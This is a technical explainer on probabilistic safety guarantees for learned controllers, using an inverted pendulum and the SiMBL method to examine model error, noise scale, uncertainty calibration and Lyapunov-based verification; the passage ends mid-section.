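# Probabilistic safety guarantees for learned controllers: how model error and noise scale affect verification

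## What is guaranteed, and for which system

A controller is a rule that decides how a machine acts, such as how hard to drive a motor given the machine's position and speed. Engineers increasingly let a computer learn such rules from data. Where the machine can break or hurt someone, they also want a guarantee that the learned rule will operate it safely. Nobody can test every situation on the real machine, so engineers often use data to learn a second function, which predicts what the machine will do next, and check the controller against those predictions. A successful check produces a probabilistic safety guarantee, which is a statement that the controller keeps the system inside a certain region with a stated probability.

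The guarantee applies first to the learned model of the machine. *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2026) gives guarantees for regions of the "learned model state space", and extends them to disturbances or model mismatch only where these have been explicitly characterised. Whether a guarantee also holds for the real machine therefore depends on how accurate the model's estimate of its own error is.

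### A pendulum with a weak motor

Much of the literature tries out its methods on one small machine: a rigid arm with a weight at the end and a motor at the pivot, which has to balance upright. Demirhan Coskun, Coskun and colleagues, in *Lyapunov-Based Certified Region-of-Attraction Estimation for Constrained LQR-Controlled Systems*, write its motion as

θ̈ = (m g l sin θ − b θ̇ + u) / (m l²), with |u| ≤ ū.

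Here θ is the angle from upright, θ̇ is the speed of rotation, and θ̈ is the rate at which that speed changes. The mass is m, the length of the arm is l, gravity is g, the damping is b, and the motor's torque is u, which cannot exceed ū. The pair (θ, θ̇) is the *state*, and the torque is the *control input*. The *controller*, called a policy in the machine-learning literature, turns the state into a control input. The *closed loop* is the pendulum and controller connected so that each state produces a torque, which then changes the state.

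The torque limit makes the problem hard. On the pendulum that Demirhan Coskun and colleagues measured, gravity exerts a torque of at most 2.98 newton-metres, when the arm is horizontal. In simulation, they limit the motor to a half, a quarter or an eighth of that. The motor can hold the arm still at up to 30 degrees from upright with the half limit, but only about 7 degrees with the eighth. Past that angle, an arm at rest begins to fall whatever the controller does. An arm that leans further may still recover if it is already swinging back, and one that is nearly upright cannot be recovered if it moves outward fast enough. The recoverable states therefore form a region in the plane of angle and speed, and its boundary is not easy to compute. Demirhan Coskun and colleagues approximated it by running 100,000 simulations from random starts for each set of parameters.

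*Safe Interactive Model-Based Learning* (SiMBL; Gallieri, Mirrazavi Salehian and colleagues, 2019) uses a simulated pendulum whose motor cannot bring the arm back from beyond 60 degrees. It defines safety as staying within a chosen subset of the permitted states and eventually returning to the target from anywhere in that subset. The *certified set* contains the starting states verified to meet this safety condition, and is normally smaller than the region from which the pendulum could actually recover.

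The *forward model* is a function that takes the current state and control input and predicts the state a fraction of a second later, with an estimate of how far off the prediction might be.

### From one step to all later steps

An *invariant set* is a set of states that the closed-loop system never leaves once inside (Tedrake, 2024, *Underactuated Robotics*). If the set contains no dangerous state, a system that starts inside it stays safe forever. This is difficult to verify because no simulation runs for infinitely many steps.

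A *Lyapunov function* makes it possible to determine a system's long-run behaviour without solving for its motion. It is a function V that is zero at the target, positive at every other state, and decreases as the system moves. Tedrake's first example is a pendulum without a motor, hanging down, with energy as V. Damping drains the energy at the rate bθ̇², so it never rises, and the arm comes to rest at the bottom. Mechanical energy alone doesn't work for balancing the pendulum upright, because potential energy is highest there, so someone has to construct or learn a V that suits the controller.

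A *level set* of V, as this literature uses the term, consists of all states with V(x) ≤ c for some number c. Picture V as a bowl with the target at the bottom; the level set is everything below a certain height. Now suppose that one step of the closed loop never raises V from any state in that set:

V(x(t+1)) ≤ V(x(t)) whenever V(x(t)) ≤ c.

If V equals 0.8c at the start, it is at most 0.8c after one step, so the new state is still in the set. The same condition applies to the new state and to each one after it, so the state stays in the set at all later steps. If V also falls strictly at every step except at the target, the state converges to the target, provided the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous (a small change in the state changes the next state by at most a fixed multiple of that change). Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with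 Stability Guarantees*, build their method on this theorem and describe the decrease as "going downhill".

The argument requires the condition to hold at every state in the set. If V jumps above c from even one state, any trajectory through that state leaves the set. The argument also requires x(t+1) to be the true next state, whereas a check on a forward model uses a predicted one.

Under a persistent disturbance, the state may be certain to stay within a set but need never settle at the target. In a one-dimensional example from Tedrake, x changes at the rate −x + x³ + α, where α is an unknown push between −¼ and ¼, and V is ½x². Without the push, x goes to zero from any start between −1 and 1. With it, the set V ≤ 1/3 (x within about 0.82 of zero) still traps the state, because the pull towards zero at its edge is stronger than the largest push. The smaller set V ≤ 1/32 (x within 0.25 of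 zero) doesn't trap the state, because a push of ¼ is stronger than the pull at its edge. The small region within which a persistent disturbance keeps the state moving is called the *ultimate bound*.

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) uses the corresponding definition for discrete steps, in which a set is robustly invariant if, from every state in it and under every permitted disturbance, the next state is also in the set. A *certificate* is a function, such as V, whose one-step behaviour implies safety over many steps if that behaviour meets stated conditions.

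### Errors that repeat and noise that does not

Forward models usually represent their uncertainty as a *Gaussian distribution*, a bell curve centred on its mean, with a width set by its *standard deviation*. About 68 per cent of draws fall within one standard deviation of the mean, 95 per cent within two and 99.7 per cent within three. Because arbitrarily large deviations have some probability, no bounded set is robustly invariant against untruncated Gaussian noise. The guarantee must therefore either assume that the noise is cut off at a chosen number of standard deviations or hold with a probability below one.

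What the bell curve stands for is a separate matter. *Process noise* is randomness in the system itself, drawn afresh at each step, such as gusts of air against the arm. *Model error* is the difference between the forward model's mean prediction and what the real system does. Suppose the model has learned a damping coefficient that is slightly too low. Then whenever the arm passes through the same state with the same torque, the prediction is off by the same amount in the same direction. Sale, Bülte and colleagues (2026), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?*, who also take a damped pendulum as their running example, point out that process noise enters independently at each instant, while a wrong parameter produces "a systematic bias that compounds over time". The difference is large even in a crude sum. A hundred independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically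 add up to about 0.1, since they partly cancel; a hundred identical errors of 0.01 add up to 1. (A real closed loop would correct or amplify some of either.)

Uncertainty that comes from randomness is called *aleatoric*, and uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge is called *epistemic*. More data can shrink only the epistemic part. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore recommends gathering information or restricting operation where uncertainty is epistemic, and using robust control where it is aleatoric, because the need for robust control can persist there however much data is collected. Frauenknecht and colleagues estimate the two separately by training several neural networks. They take the variance that the networks predict as the process noise, and the disagreement between the networks as a sign of model error.

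In SiMBL the real system is deterministic, so there is no process noise for the model to learn. The forward model's independent Gaussian noise instead represents uncertainty about a fixed function.

### Three probabilities behind one phrase

"Safe with high probability" can refer to at least three different probabilities, and they do not substitute for one another.

*Coverage* is the probability that the true next state lies in the region the forward model predicts. Gallieri and colleagues call this the fundamental assumption of model-based safe learning and concede that most neural networks have trouble meeting it. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume it in a strong form: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie within a suitable multiple of the model's standard deviation for all states, all inputs and all stages of learning at once. If the model's error bands contain the true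 function, they contain it at every step, so this probability does not shrink over time and the downhill argument can be repeated indefinitely. A weaker assumption covers one prediction at a time, and the probability that every prediction is correct then falls with the number of steps. If each prediction region contains the next state with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that a hundred consecutive regions all do is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

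Another probability is that a *sampled check* has missed a violation. A computer that tests the safety condition at randomly chosen states may draw none from a small patch where the condition fails. This risk would remain even if the forward model were perfect, because it comes from the draw of test points. It can also be combined with other probabilities. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) nests three: a confidence over the samples, a share of the states in the safe set, and a probability that the system, starting from such a state, is still in the set one step later. One might have, for instance, 99 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of the states have at least a 98 per cent chance of staying safe at the next step. Shortening this to "98 per cent safe" omits the other two numbers and the restriction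 to one step. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of this form does not cover every possible trajectory.

In the most ordinary sense, a safety guarantee means that a *random trajectory* stays safe. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, seek a controller that, from every permitted start, keeps the system out of the unsafe states with probability at least p. This probability is over the disturbances during the whole run. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, limit the run to a finite number of steps and estimate the disturbance from samples, so their result has a confidence over the samples as well as a probability of staying safe. They assume that how the state evolves is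 known. Chatterjee and colleagues observe that most models in control are imperfect approximations inferred from data, and they use random disturbances to represent that uncertainty too. Their p therefore applies to the model, and whether the real system behaves like the model is again a question of coverage.

### From Lyapunov to SiMBL

Aleksandr Lyapunov developed the downhill argument in the 1890s for systems with known equations. Robust control later added disturbances within known limits, using worst-case analysis to find a safe region and a controller that keeps the system in it. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) dates the first proposals for safe learning to around 2000, when Lyapunov-based methods let a learning program switch between precomputed controllers. Learned dynamics models came next, many of them Gaussian processes,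 which return a predicted value and a standard deviation for every input. In *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems* (2016), Bobiti and Lazar divided the state space into boxes and verified that V decreases using one sample per box. Berkenkamp and colleagues applied that method to Gaussian-process models, and Bobiti extended it to black-box simulations with a probabilistic check.

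SiMBL uses neural networks for nearly every component. Gallieri and colleagues train a forward model, a Lyapunov function and a controller, starting with data collected by an existing safe controller, and then check the result with an extension of Bobiti's probabilistic method. A hyperparameter, the *maximum noise scale* σ_w, caps the standard deviation that the forward model can predict. The probability in their safety theorem is the coverage multiplied by the probability attached to the sampled check, so 0.99 for each gives about 0.98, and it applies only to the next time step. For the pendulum, they ran the check on the simulator itself, with 5,000 samples; without a simulator, they would run it on the forward model. The check passed, which is evidence about the simulated pendulum but does not test whether a pass on the learned model would also hold for the simulator.

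Gallieri and colleagues note that training can get stuck at a solution where the safe set has shrunk to almost nothing, and they give this as a reason why the computationally intensive check is necessary. When this happens, they write, "usually the forward model is not accurate enough". The other cause they name is that "the uncertainty hyperparameter σ_w is too large".

Gallieri and colleagues base this diagnosis on practical experience. They give no proof and no count of cases to support the word "usually", so other causes are possible. They kept σ_w at 0.01 in their experiments with the learned pendulum model, so they did not test larger values there. The diagnosis also explains only safe sets that collapse during training, and a check can fail even when the set is reasonably large.

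## How the forward model estimates its own error

Gallieri and colleagues name two causes of a collapsed safe set, both in the forward model. The model learns to make predictions and to estimate their error in a single training run, so the correct interpretation of the error estimate depends on the details of that training.

### SiMBL's recurrent network

In SiMBL, the predicted next state is

x̂(t+1) = x̂(t) + dt · [μ(x̂(t), u(t)) + ŵ(t)].

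Here dt is the length of a time step, μ is the predicted rate of change of the state, and ŵ is a random error in that rate. The error is Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation

Σ(x̂, u) = σ_w · sigm(Σ_net(x̂, u)).

Σ_net is a neural network, and sigm is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The standard deviation therefore varies with the state and the control input but stays below σ_w. The model is *recurrent*, meaning each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction.

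For the pendulum, μ and ŵ each have two components, one for the angle and one for the speed. Gallieri and colleagues build in the fact that the angle changes at a rate equal to the speed, so the network only has to learn the acceleration. They also make Σ diagonal, so the two components of ŵ are independent. They describe this assumption as limiting but common.

They also call σ_w "a finite maximum variance", although they call Σ, the quantity it caps, a standard deviation. If 0.01 were the maximum variance, the standard deviation could be as high as 0.1, ten times as much. σ_w is most naturally read as a standard deviation, because their formulas for the loss and the prediction region both treat it as one. Speeds in the model are in units of 2π radians per second, so 0.01 is equivalent to an acceleration error of about 0.06 radians per second squared.

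### The three terms of the loss

The *loss* is the quantity that training minimises. In SiMBL it has three terms, and the first measures how well the model fits the data.

When a network predicts a mean m and a standard deviation s for an observation y, the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood,

½ [ln s² + (y − m)² / s²].

Increasing s raises the first part and lowers the second. The minimum is at s² = (y − m)², so over many observations s settles near the typical size of the error. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that a variance learned this way counts the whole prediction error as noise. That would suit a safety check, because a model error that repeats would still widen the band.

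The estimated variance can be too small or too large. A large network can fit its training data almost perfectly, including the noise, and as the training errors vanish, so does the predicted variance. Jordahn and colleagues found that this gives extremely poor uncertainty estimates on new data unless the variance is fitted or rescaled on data not used to fit the mean. Overestimates come from the division by s², which gives an error little influence on the mean where the predicted variance is large. Training can then end with a bad prediction and a wide band around it. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) counters this by weighting each data point by a power of its predicted variance.

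SiMBL's first term differs from the usual loss. It draws random values of ŵ, runs the model forward over sequences of ten steps, and compares the sampled states with the measurements, allowing for a separate measurement noise with a learned standard deviation σ_y. For one step and one coordinate, if the prediction without ŵ is off by r, the expected loss is, up to a constant,

(r² + dt²Σ²) / (2σ_y²) + ln σ_y.

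A larger Σ always increases this expression, however large r is. Read literally, the term therefore pushes Σ towards zero wherever there is data, even where the predictions are bad, and σ_y grows to account for the error. Gallieri and colleagues then assume that σ_y is negligible when they design the controller. On this reading, Σ mostly reflects how much data lies near a state and only indirectly how wrong the predictions are there.

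*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examines the same kind of loss in a dynamics model for a four-legged robot. The model's released code takes the squared error of a sampled prediction. Singh rebuilt the model and showed that this loss is lowest when the predicted standard deviation is zero, and that the model's predicted variance does collapse.

SiMBL's second term works against such a collapse. It is a *noise contrastive prior*, which penalises the model for being confident where it has no data. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the model's error distribution and a Gaussian with standard deviation σ_w. For one coordinate it equals

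ln(σ_w/Σ) + Σ²/(2σ_w²) − ½,

which is zero at Σ = σ_w, about 0.3 at half of σ_w and 1.8 at a tenth of it. Gallieri and colleagues evaluate it along predictions that start from "background" states, which for the first model they draw uniformly. Where there are no data, nothing opposes this term and Σ rises towards σ_w. Near data, it competes with the first term.

The idea comes from Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*. They add random noise to the training inputs to produce inputs just outside the data, and train the network to be uncertain there. They hypothesize that uncertainty at the edge of the data will spread to everything beyond it. In a one-dimensional test with data in only two regions, networks were overconfident outside those regions unless they used the prior. On a set of 700,000 flight delays, where the training data resembled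 the test data, the prior made no difference to the likelihood score. These experiments measured average prediction quality and how well the uncertainty guided the choice of new data. They did not test whether an uncertainty band of stated width contains the true value at each state, which a safety check requires.

SiMBL also reverses the direction of the KL divergence that Hafner and colleagues use, and so penalizes a very small Σ much less. When the predicted standard deviation is a tenth of σ_w, the penalty is about 1.8, whereas in the original direction it would be about 47. Hafner and colleagues saw no significant difference between the two directions in preliminary experiments, but they say the question needs more study.

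The third term applies only when an earlier version of the model exists. Wherever the new Σ exceeds the old one on the training data, the loss increases by the difference, while a smaller Σ adds no penalty. This keeps the model from becoming less certain as it learns, but it also penalizes raising Σ where the old model was overconfident.

### The double role of σ_w

The maximum noise scale thus does two jobs. Through the contrastive prior it sets the level of uncertainty that the model reports where it has no data, and through the sigmoid it is a ceiling everywhere. If the safety condition allows for errors of up to σ̄ standard deviations, no prediction region can cover an error in any coordinate larger than

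σ̄ · σ_w · dt

in one step.

With σ_w = 0.01, as in the pendulum experiments, and an assumed σ̄ of 3, the region covers acceleration errors up to about 0.19 radians per second squared. Gravity contributes 4.9 radians per second squared for a one-metre arm leaning 30 degrees from upright, so a 4 per cent error in the model's estimate of this contribution falls outside the region. More data could correct μ, but Σ cannot rise far enough to cover the error.

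The two uses of σ_w require different values. At a state far from any data, the prediction could be wrong by as much as the acceleration itself. Covering an error that large would take a σ_w at least tens of times 0.01 for this machine, and hundreds of times 0.01 for a fast enough machine measured in the same units. With σ_w at 0.01, even the model's largest error estimate for a state it has never visited implies that the predicted acceleration is right to within 0.06 radians per second squared about two-thirds of the time. A σ_w large enough to reflect the possible error there would also raise Σ near the data, and Gallieri and colleagues note that the safe set generally shrinks as σ_w grows.

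### Why more data can shrink the safe set

Gallieri and colleagues at first found that a model retrained on more data was sometimes less certain in some regions than the previous model. More data means larger batches or more of them, which changes the course of the optimisation, so a network retrained from scratch can end up with quite different weights and a different final loss. Where the new model was less certain, the controller had more uncertainty to overcome, and the safe set could shrink.

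They describe four remedies:

- The sigmoid limits the uncertainty to σ_w.
- The third loss term discourages any increase in uncertainty on the training data.
- After the first model, they keep a background point only if the previous model's Σ there was at least half of σ_w, so that the contrastive prior does not raise uncertainty in regions the model already knows.
- They stop training once the loss reaches the previous model's final value.

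With these in place, and with training data that covered a widening range of states, the uncertainty and the safe set improved as the data grew to 90,000 points. More data did not improve either, although the safe set had not reached its largest possible size.

The first three remedies all hold down the estimated uncertainty, and none of the four remedies checks whether the lower estimate is correct. Model selection may lower the estimate further. Gallieri and colleagues presented results from the model with the best predictions on validation data and the largest safe set, and choosing for a large safe set favours models with small error estimates. They do note that more data enlarges the safe set only if the uncertainty falls while the predictions stay comparably accurate.

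### Gaussian processes

*Gaussian-process regression* obtains its error estimate from a formula. It begins with a *kernel* k(x, x′), which states how strongly the function's values at two inputs are assumed to be correlated before any data arrive. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, name the squared-exponential kernel as the customary choice:

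k(x, x′) = λ exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²).

The scale λ is the variance assumed before seeing data, and the *length scale* ℓ is the distance over which function values stay similar. Given inputs X with observed values Y, the predicted mean and variance at a new input x are

μ(x) = k(x, X) [K + σ_n² I]⁻¹ Y,

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + σ_n² I]⁻¹ k(X, x),

where K contains the kernel values between all pairs of data inputs, I is the identity matrix and σ_n² is the assumed variance of the observation noise.

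The observed values Y enter the mean but not the variance. The width of the band therefore depends on where the data lie and on the chosen settings; it does not grow when observations contradict the predictions, unless someone refits the settings. With a single data point x₁ and λ = 1, the variance reduces to 1 − k(x, x₁)² / (1 + σ_n²), which makes the effect of each setting easy to calculate:

| σ_n | ℓ | Standard deviation at the data point | Standard deviation one unit away |
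|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 1.05 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

A longer length scale lets each data point reduce uncertainty farther away, and a larger noise setting makes each point less informative. Far from all data the standard deviation returns to its maximum, √λ, so √λ has the same double role as σ_w. Unlike σ_w, √λ normally comes from the data, because users fit λ, ℓ and σ_n by maximising the probability that the model assigns to the observations. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that this optimisation can reach only a local optimum. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) describes the usual next step, holding the fitted values fixed while computing error bounds. The resulting band does not include uncertainty about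 those values.

The remaining setting is the multiplier β, which turns the standard deviation into an error band, μ(x) ± βσ(x). For the band to contain the true function at all inputs at once with probability at least 1 − δ, one well-known result, as Reed, Laurenti and colleagues (2024) state it in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, requires

β = B + R √(2(Γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

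B is an upper limit on the function's norm, a measure of its complexity relative to the kernel. R describes the size of the noise, and Γ is the most information the observations could provide about the function. With B = 1, R = 0.5, Γ = 5 and δ = 0.05, β is about 3.1. B cannot be calculated from the data, and Γ is hard to compute accurately. Scampicchio and colleagues say that the choice of β is therefore typically heuristic. When β is chosen by judgement, the stated probability no longer follows from the theorem.

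That result also sets σ_n² = 1 + 2/m for m data points, however small the real noise is. With 20 points, σ_n is 1.05, as in the last row of the table. Reed and colleagues derive a different bound for noise with a known maximum. Their bound has a separate term for the effect of noise, so they can choose a smaller σ_n and get narrower bands. The choice of bound affects what a controller can do. In a safe-control benchmark in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026), the algorithm succeeded least often with one of the older bounds.

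### Bayesian networks and ensembles

There is no counterpart to this theorem for neural networks. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) makes the same coverage assumption as Berkenkamp and colleagues. Functions of bounded norm under a known kernel satisfy this assumption, but a neural network's one-step predictions need to be recalibrated first.

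A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. It predicts by averaging over the networks that this distribution makes plausible, and the spread of their predictions indicates how much uncertainty remains given the data. (SiMBL also calls its model Bayesian, but its formulas put the distribution on ŵ and treat the weights as constants.) Computing the exact distribution over weights is generally intractable, so engineers approximate it. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) uses two methods, one that draws samples of the weights and one that fits a Gaussian to the distribution, and stresses that its safety results are valid only for the approximation used.

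A simpler alternative is an *ensemble*, a group of networks whose disagreement serves as the error estimate, as in the work of Frauenknecht and colleagues. The robot model that Singh tested has five members. Over 100 steps, their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error, so it was a good guide to where the model was most wrong. But it greatly underestimated the size of the error. The true state was within one standard deviation of the prediction only 4.6 per cent of the time over those steps, when it should have been 68 per cent.

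Part of the shortfall came from the released code, which feeds the average prediction back to all five members at each step, so their differences cannot accumulate. Letting each member continue from its own prediction raised the figure to 33 per cent. The members also share most of their network, and an error in the shared part does not make them disagree. Singh studied one robot walking with one gait, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems. The study does show that an error estimate can rank states correctly while being far too small, which matters because a safety certificate depends on the size of the error rather than the ranking.

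### Measuring calibration

An error estimate is *calibrated* if errors of each size occur as often as it predicts. The usual test uses recorded transitions held out of training and counts how often the true next state falls within one or two predicted standard deviations of the predicted mean. For a calibrated Gaussian, these shares are 68 and 95 per cent. Singh also divides the average absolute error by the average predicted standard deviation, which should give 0.80. A model can achieve high coverage, the share of true states inside the predicted band, by making the band very wide, so *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) also reports the average width.

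If the bands turn out too narrow, *conformal prediction* can widen them by the right amount. In one dimension, it divides the size of each held-out error by the predicted standard deviation and finds the value that 90 per cent of these ratios are below, with a small correction for the finite sample. If that value is 2.5, the 90 per cent band becomes the mean plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations. The method works for any distribution of errors, as long as the held-out transitions and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

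The 90 per cent is an average over states, so coverage can be much lower in some of them. Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, simulated a robot whose model was right on normal floor but wrong on slippery patches, where the robot gathered speed faster. Without calibration, the model's 90 per cent regions contained the next state 90 per cent of the time on normal floor and 6.4 per cent of the time on the slippery patches. Scaling every region by the same factor raised coverage on the patches only to 62 to 72 per cent, depending on the map. On normal floor it gave 100 per cent coverage, with regions 40 to 53 times larger than necessary. Using separate factors for different conditions brought coverage to 90 to 94 per cent in both places.

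Even separate factors guarantee coverage only on average within each group of conditions. Marques and Berenson cite a proof that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage at every individual state from finite data unless its regions are too large to be useful. The downhill argument for safety requires the prediction to be right at every state in the set, so the Gaussian-process theorem assumes a limit on the function's complexity.

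For SiMBL, Gallieri and colleagues propose estimating coverage by cross-validation and improving it by adjusting σ_w, but they report no measured coverage for the pendulum. Multiplying σ_w by a factor after training multiplies Σ by the same factor at every state, so it cannot change how Σ varies between states. Retraining with a new σ_w could change this pattern. In either case, the data come from the initial controller with random variation added. The learned controller applies different inputs and visits different states, so coverage measured on those data may not hold when it is used.

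## Turning an uncertain prediction into a worst-case safety condition

The downhill argument needs a definite next state, but the forward model gives a bell curve of possible ones. SiMBL therefore starts from a condition on probability. It looks for a controller and a function V such that, from every state in the safe set,

P[V(x̂(t+1)) − V(x(t)) ≤ −ℓ(x(t), u(t))] ≥ 1 − ε.

This is a *chance constraint*. The probability is over the model's random error ŵ, and ε is a small permitted failure rate. ℓ is the amount by which V has to fall. It is zero at the target and grows with the squares of the state and the control input, so V must fall by a clear margin when the state is far from the target.

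To check this constraint directly, one would have to work out, at every state, how much of the bell curve lands where V is low enough. V is a neural network, so there is no formula for that. Gallieri and colleagues instead cut off the bell curve and require V to fall for every next state in the region W that is left:

max V(x̂(t+1)) − V(x(t)) ≤ −ℓ(x(t), u(t)), with the maximum over all x̂(t+1) in W.

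If W contains the model's next state with probability at least 1 − ε, this worst-case condition implies the chance constraint, but the chance constraint does not imply the worst-case condition. Take V = x² in one dimension, a current state of 0.5, and a predicted next state with mean 0.45 and standard deviation 0.015, and let ℓ be 0.01. V must then fall from 0.25 to 0.24 or less, which happens with a probability of about 99.6 per cent, so a 99 per cent chance constraint is satisfied. The largest value of V within two standard deviations of the mean is 0.48² = 0.230, which passes the worst-case condition, but within three it is 0.495² = 0.245, which fails. The result can therefore depend on the truncation level σ̄ even when the model and the controller stay the same.

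*Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) treats model error and random noise separately, and does not cut off the noise. It uses a bounded set that contains the model error with a stated probability, for all states, inputs and times at once, and handles the noise through chance constraints. SiMBL's single region corresponds to this model-error set, because the real system in SiMBL has no random noise.

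Gupta and Hwang (2020) also use a worst case in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*. They estimate a box of possible errors from validation data and assume that an adversary picks the most harmful error in the box at each state. Their box is the same size everywhere, whereas SiMBL's region grows and shrinks with the predicted standard deviation.

### The diamond and its corners

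For a system with two state variables, SiMBL's region contains the next states whose errors satisfy

|ŵ₁|/Σ₁ + |ŵ₂|/Σ₂ ≤ σ̄.

This is a diamond centred on the mean prediction. Its four corners, two along each axis, lie σ̄ standard deviations from the centre, or σ̄ · Σ · dt in the units of the state. With n state variables, a diamond has 2n corners and a box has 2ⁿ, so with ten variables the diamond has 20 and the box has 1,024. The diamond therefore takes less computation to check, but it contains fewer of the possible errors than the box around it.

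Gallieri and colleagues evaluate V only at the corners of the diamond and use the largest value as the maximum. This is exact if V is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every point in the diamond is a weighted average of the corners. If V is convex, its value at any such point is at most the same weighted average of its corner values, which cannot exceed the largest corner value.

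SiMBL's V has the form

V(x) = xᵀ(ηI + N(x)ᵀN(x))x + ψ(x),

where N is a neural network that outputs a matrix, η is a small positive constant, and ψ raises V outside a chosen operating region. For the pendulum, that region extends to about 54 degrees on either side of upright. The formula makes V positive everywhere except at the target. It does not make V convex, because N changes with the state. Suppose V is 0.30 at all four corners, and a ridge of height 0.34 runs through the middle of the diamond. If V has to fall to 0.32, the corner check passes, yet a next state on the ridge violates the condition.

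The error from checking only the corners depends on the size of the diamond. In the pendulum experiments, with σ_w = 0.01 and an assumed σ̄ of 3, every corner is within 0.03 · dt of the centre. A smooth V is close to a plane over such a short distance, and a plane's highest point over a diamond is always at a corner. The approximation is less reliable for larger noise regions because V can curve more across them.

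Making V convex would avoid the problem. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) trains networks that are convex by construction, for which a corner check would be exact. It uses convexity instead to ensure that V is positive away from the target, and it assumes that the dynamics are known. However, a convex V has only convex level sets, so it cannot match a nonconvex safe region. One can also compute a guaranteed upper limit on V over each region. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) does this using limits on the network's second and third derivatives and a search that repeatedly divides the state space into smaller pieces.

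SiMBL moves the diamond during training to compensate for checking only its corners. In each round, Gallieri and colleagues shift the centre by a random error drawn from the model's own Gaussian distribution. Over many rounds the corners land in different places, so they can hit a ridge that the unshifted corners would miss. The shift also makes training stricter. If σ̄ is 3, a given corner lies more than four standard deviations from the mean prediction in about 16 per cent of draws. For a convex V, the highest corner value, averaged over shifts, is never lower than it would be without a shift. This need not hold for a non-convex V, and a violation that only rare shifts reveal adds little to the average. Gallieri and colleagues report that training with the diamond fixed in place "didn't seem to produce valid results", but give no further detail.

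### Training V and the controller in turn

Write D(x) for the amount by which the worst-case condition fails at state x:

D(x) = max V(x̂(t+1)) − V(x) + ℓ(x, K(x)).

Here K is the controller, and the maximum is over the corners of the shifted diamond. The condition holds at x if D(x) is zero or negative. SiMBL trains V together with a level l, and the candidate safe set consists of all states with V(x) ≤ l. The loss at one state is

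J(x) = 1[V(x) ≤ l] · max(D(x), 0) / (ρV(x)) + sign(D(x)) · (l − V(x)),

averaged over a grid of states. The factor 1[V(x) ≤ l] is one inside the candidate set and zero outside.

The first part penalises states inside the set at which V does not decrease, and the constant ρ adjusts the weight of this penalty. In the second part, the sign is positive where the condition fails, so training can reduce the loss by lowering l or raising V(x), both of which push the state out of the set. Where the condition holds, the sign is negative, so training raises l or lowers V(x) instead, which expands the set to include states that pass.

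Gallieri and colleagues adapted this loss from *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (2018), in which Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause tried to find level sets that fit the true safe region. A quadratic V has elliptical level sets, and the largest ellipse on which V decreases may leave out much of that region. Richards and colleagues took the controller as given. They simulated the system for several steps from states just outside the current safe set to find where the set could expand, and used the results as labels for a classifier. SiMBL also trains the controller, and it needs only one predicted step for each state because the sign of D replaces the label.

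The controller's loss also counts only states inside the candidate set. For each of them it is

ℓ(x, u) + max [V(x̂(t+1)) − γ log(l − V(x̂(t+1)))],

averaged over the random shifts. The first term keeps the control effort down, and the second favours inputs whose worst predicted outcome is far downhill. The last term is a *log barrier*, which grows without limit as a predicted state approaches the edge of the set. With l = 1 and γ = 1, it is 0.7 when V of the predicted state is 0.5, 2.3 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. The barrier takes the place of a strict requirement that every prediction stay inside, so a low average loss does not show that every prediction did.

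For the pendulum, Gallieri and colleagues alternated ten updates of V and l with ten updates of the controller and repeated this 61 times, on a uniform grid of 10,000 states. They first used the pendulum's exact equations. The safe set and the controller moved towards those of a *linear quadratic regulator*, a standard optimal controller for linear systems, and came closest after about 50 rounds. So the procedure can produce a sensible set when the model is right.

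### How training can end in a very small set

The loss shows how a large noise region can make the set collapse. The level l appears only in the sorting term and in the on-off factor, which has no useful gradient. A small increase in l raises the loss at every failing state and lowers it by the same amount at every passing state. Gradient descent therefore raises l while most grid states pass and lowers it while most fail, no matter how narrowly they pass or fail.

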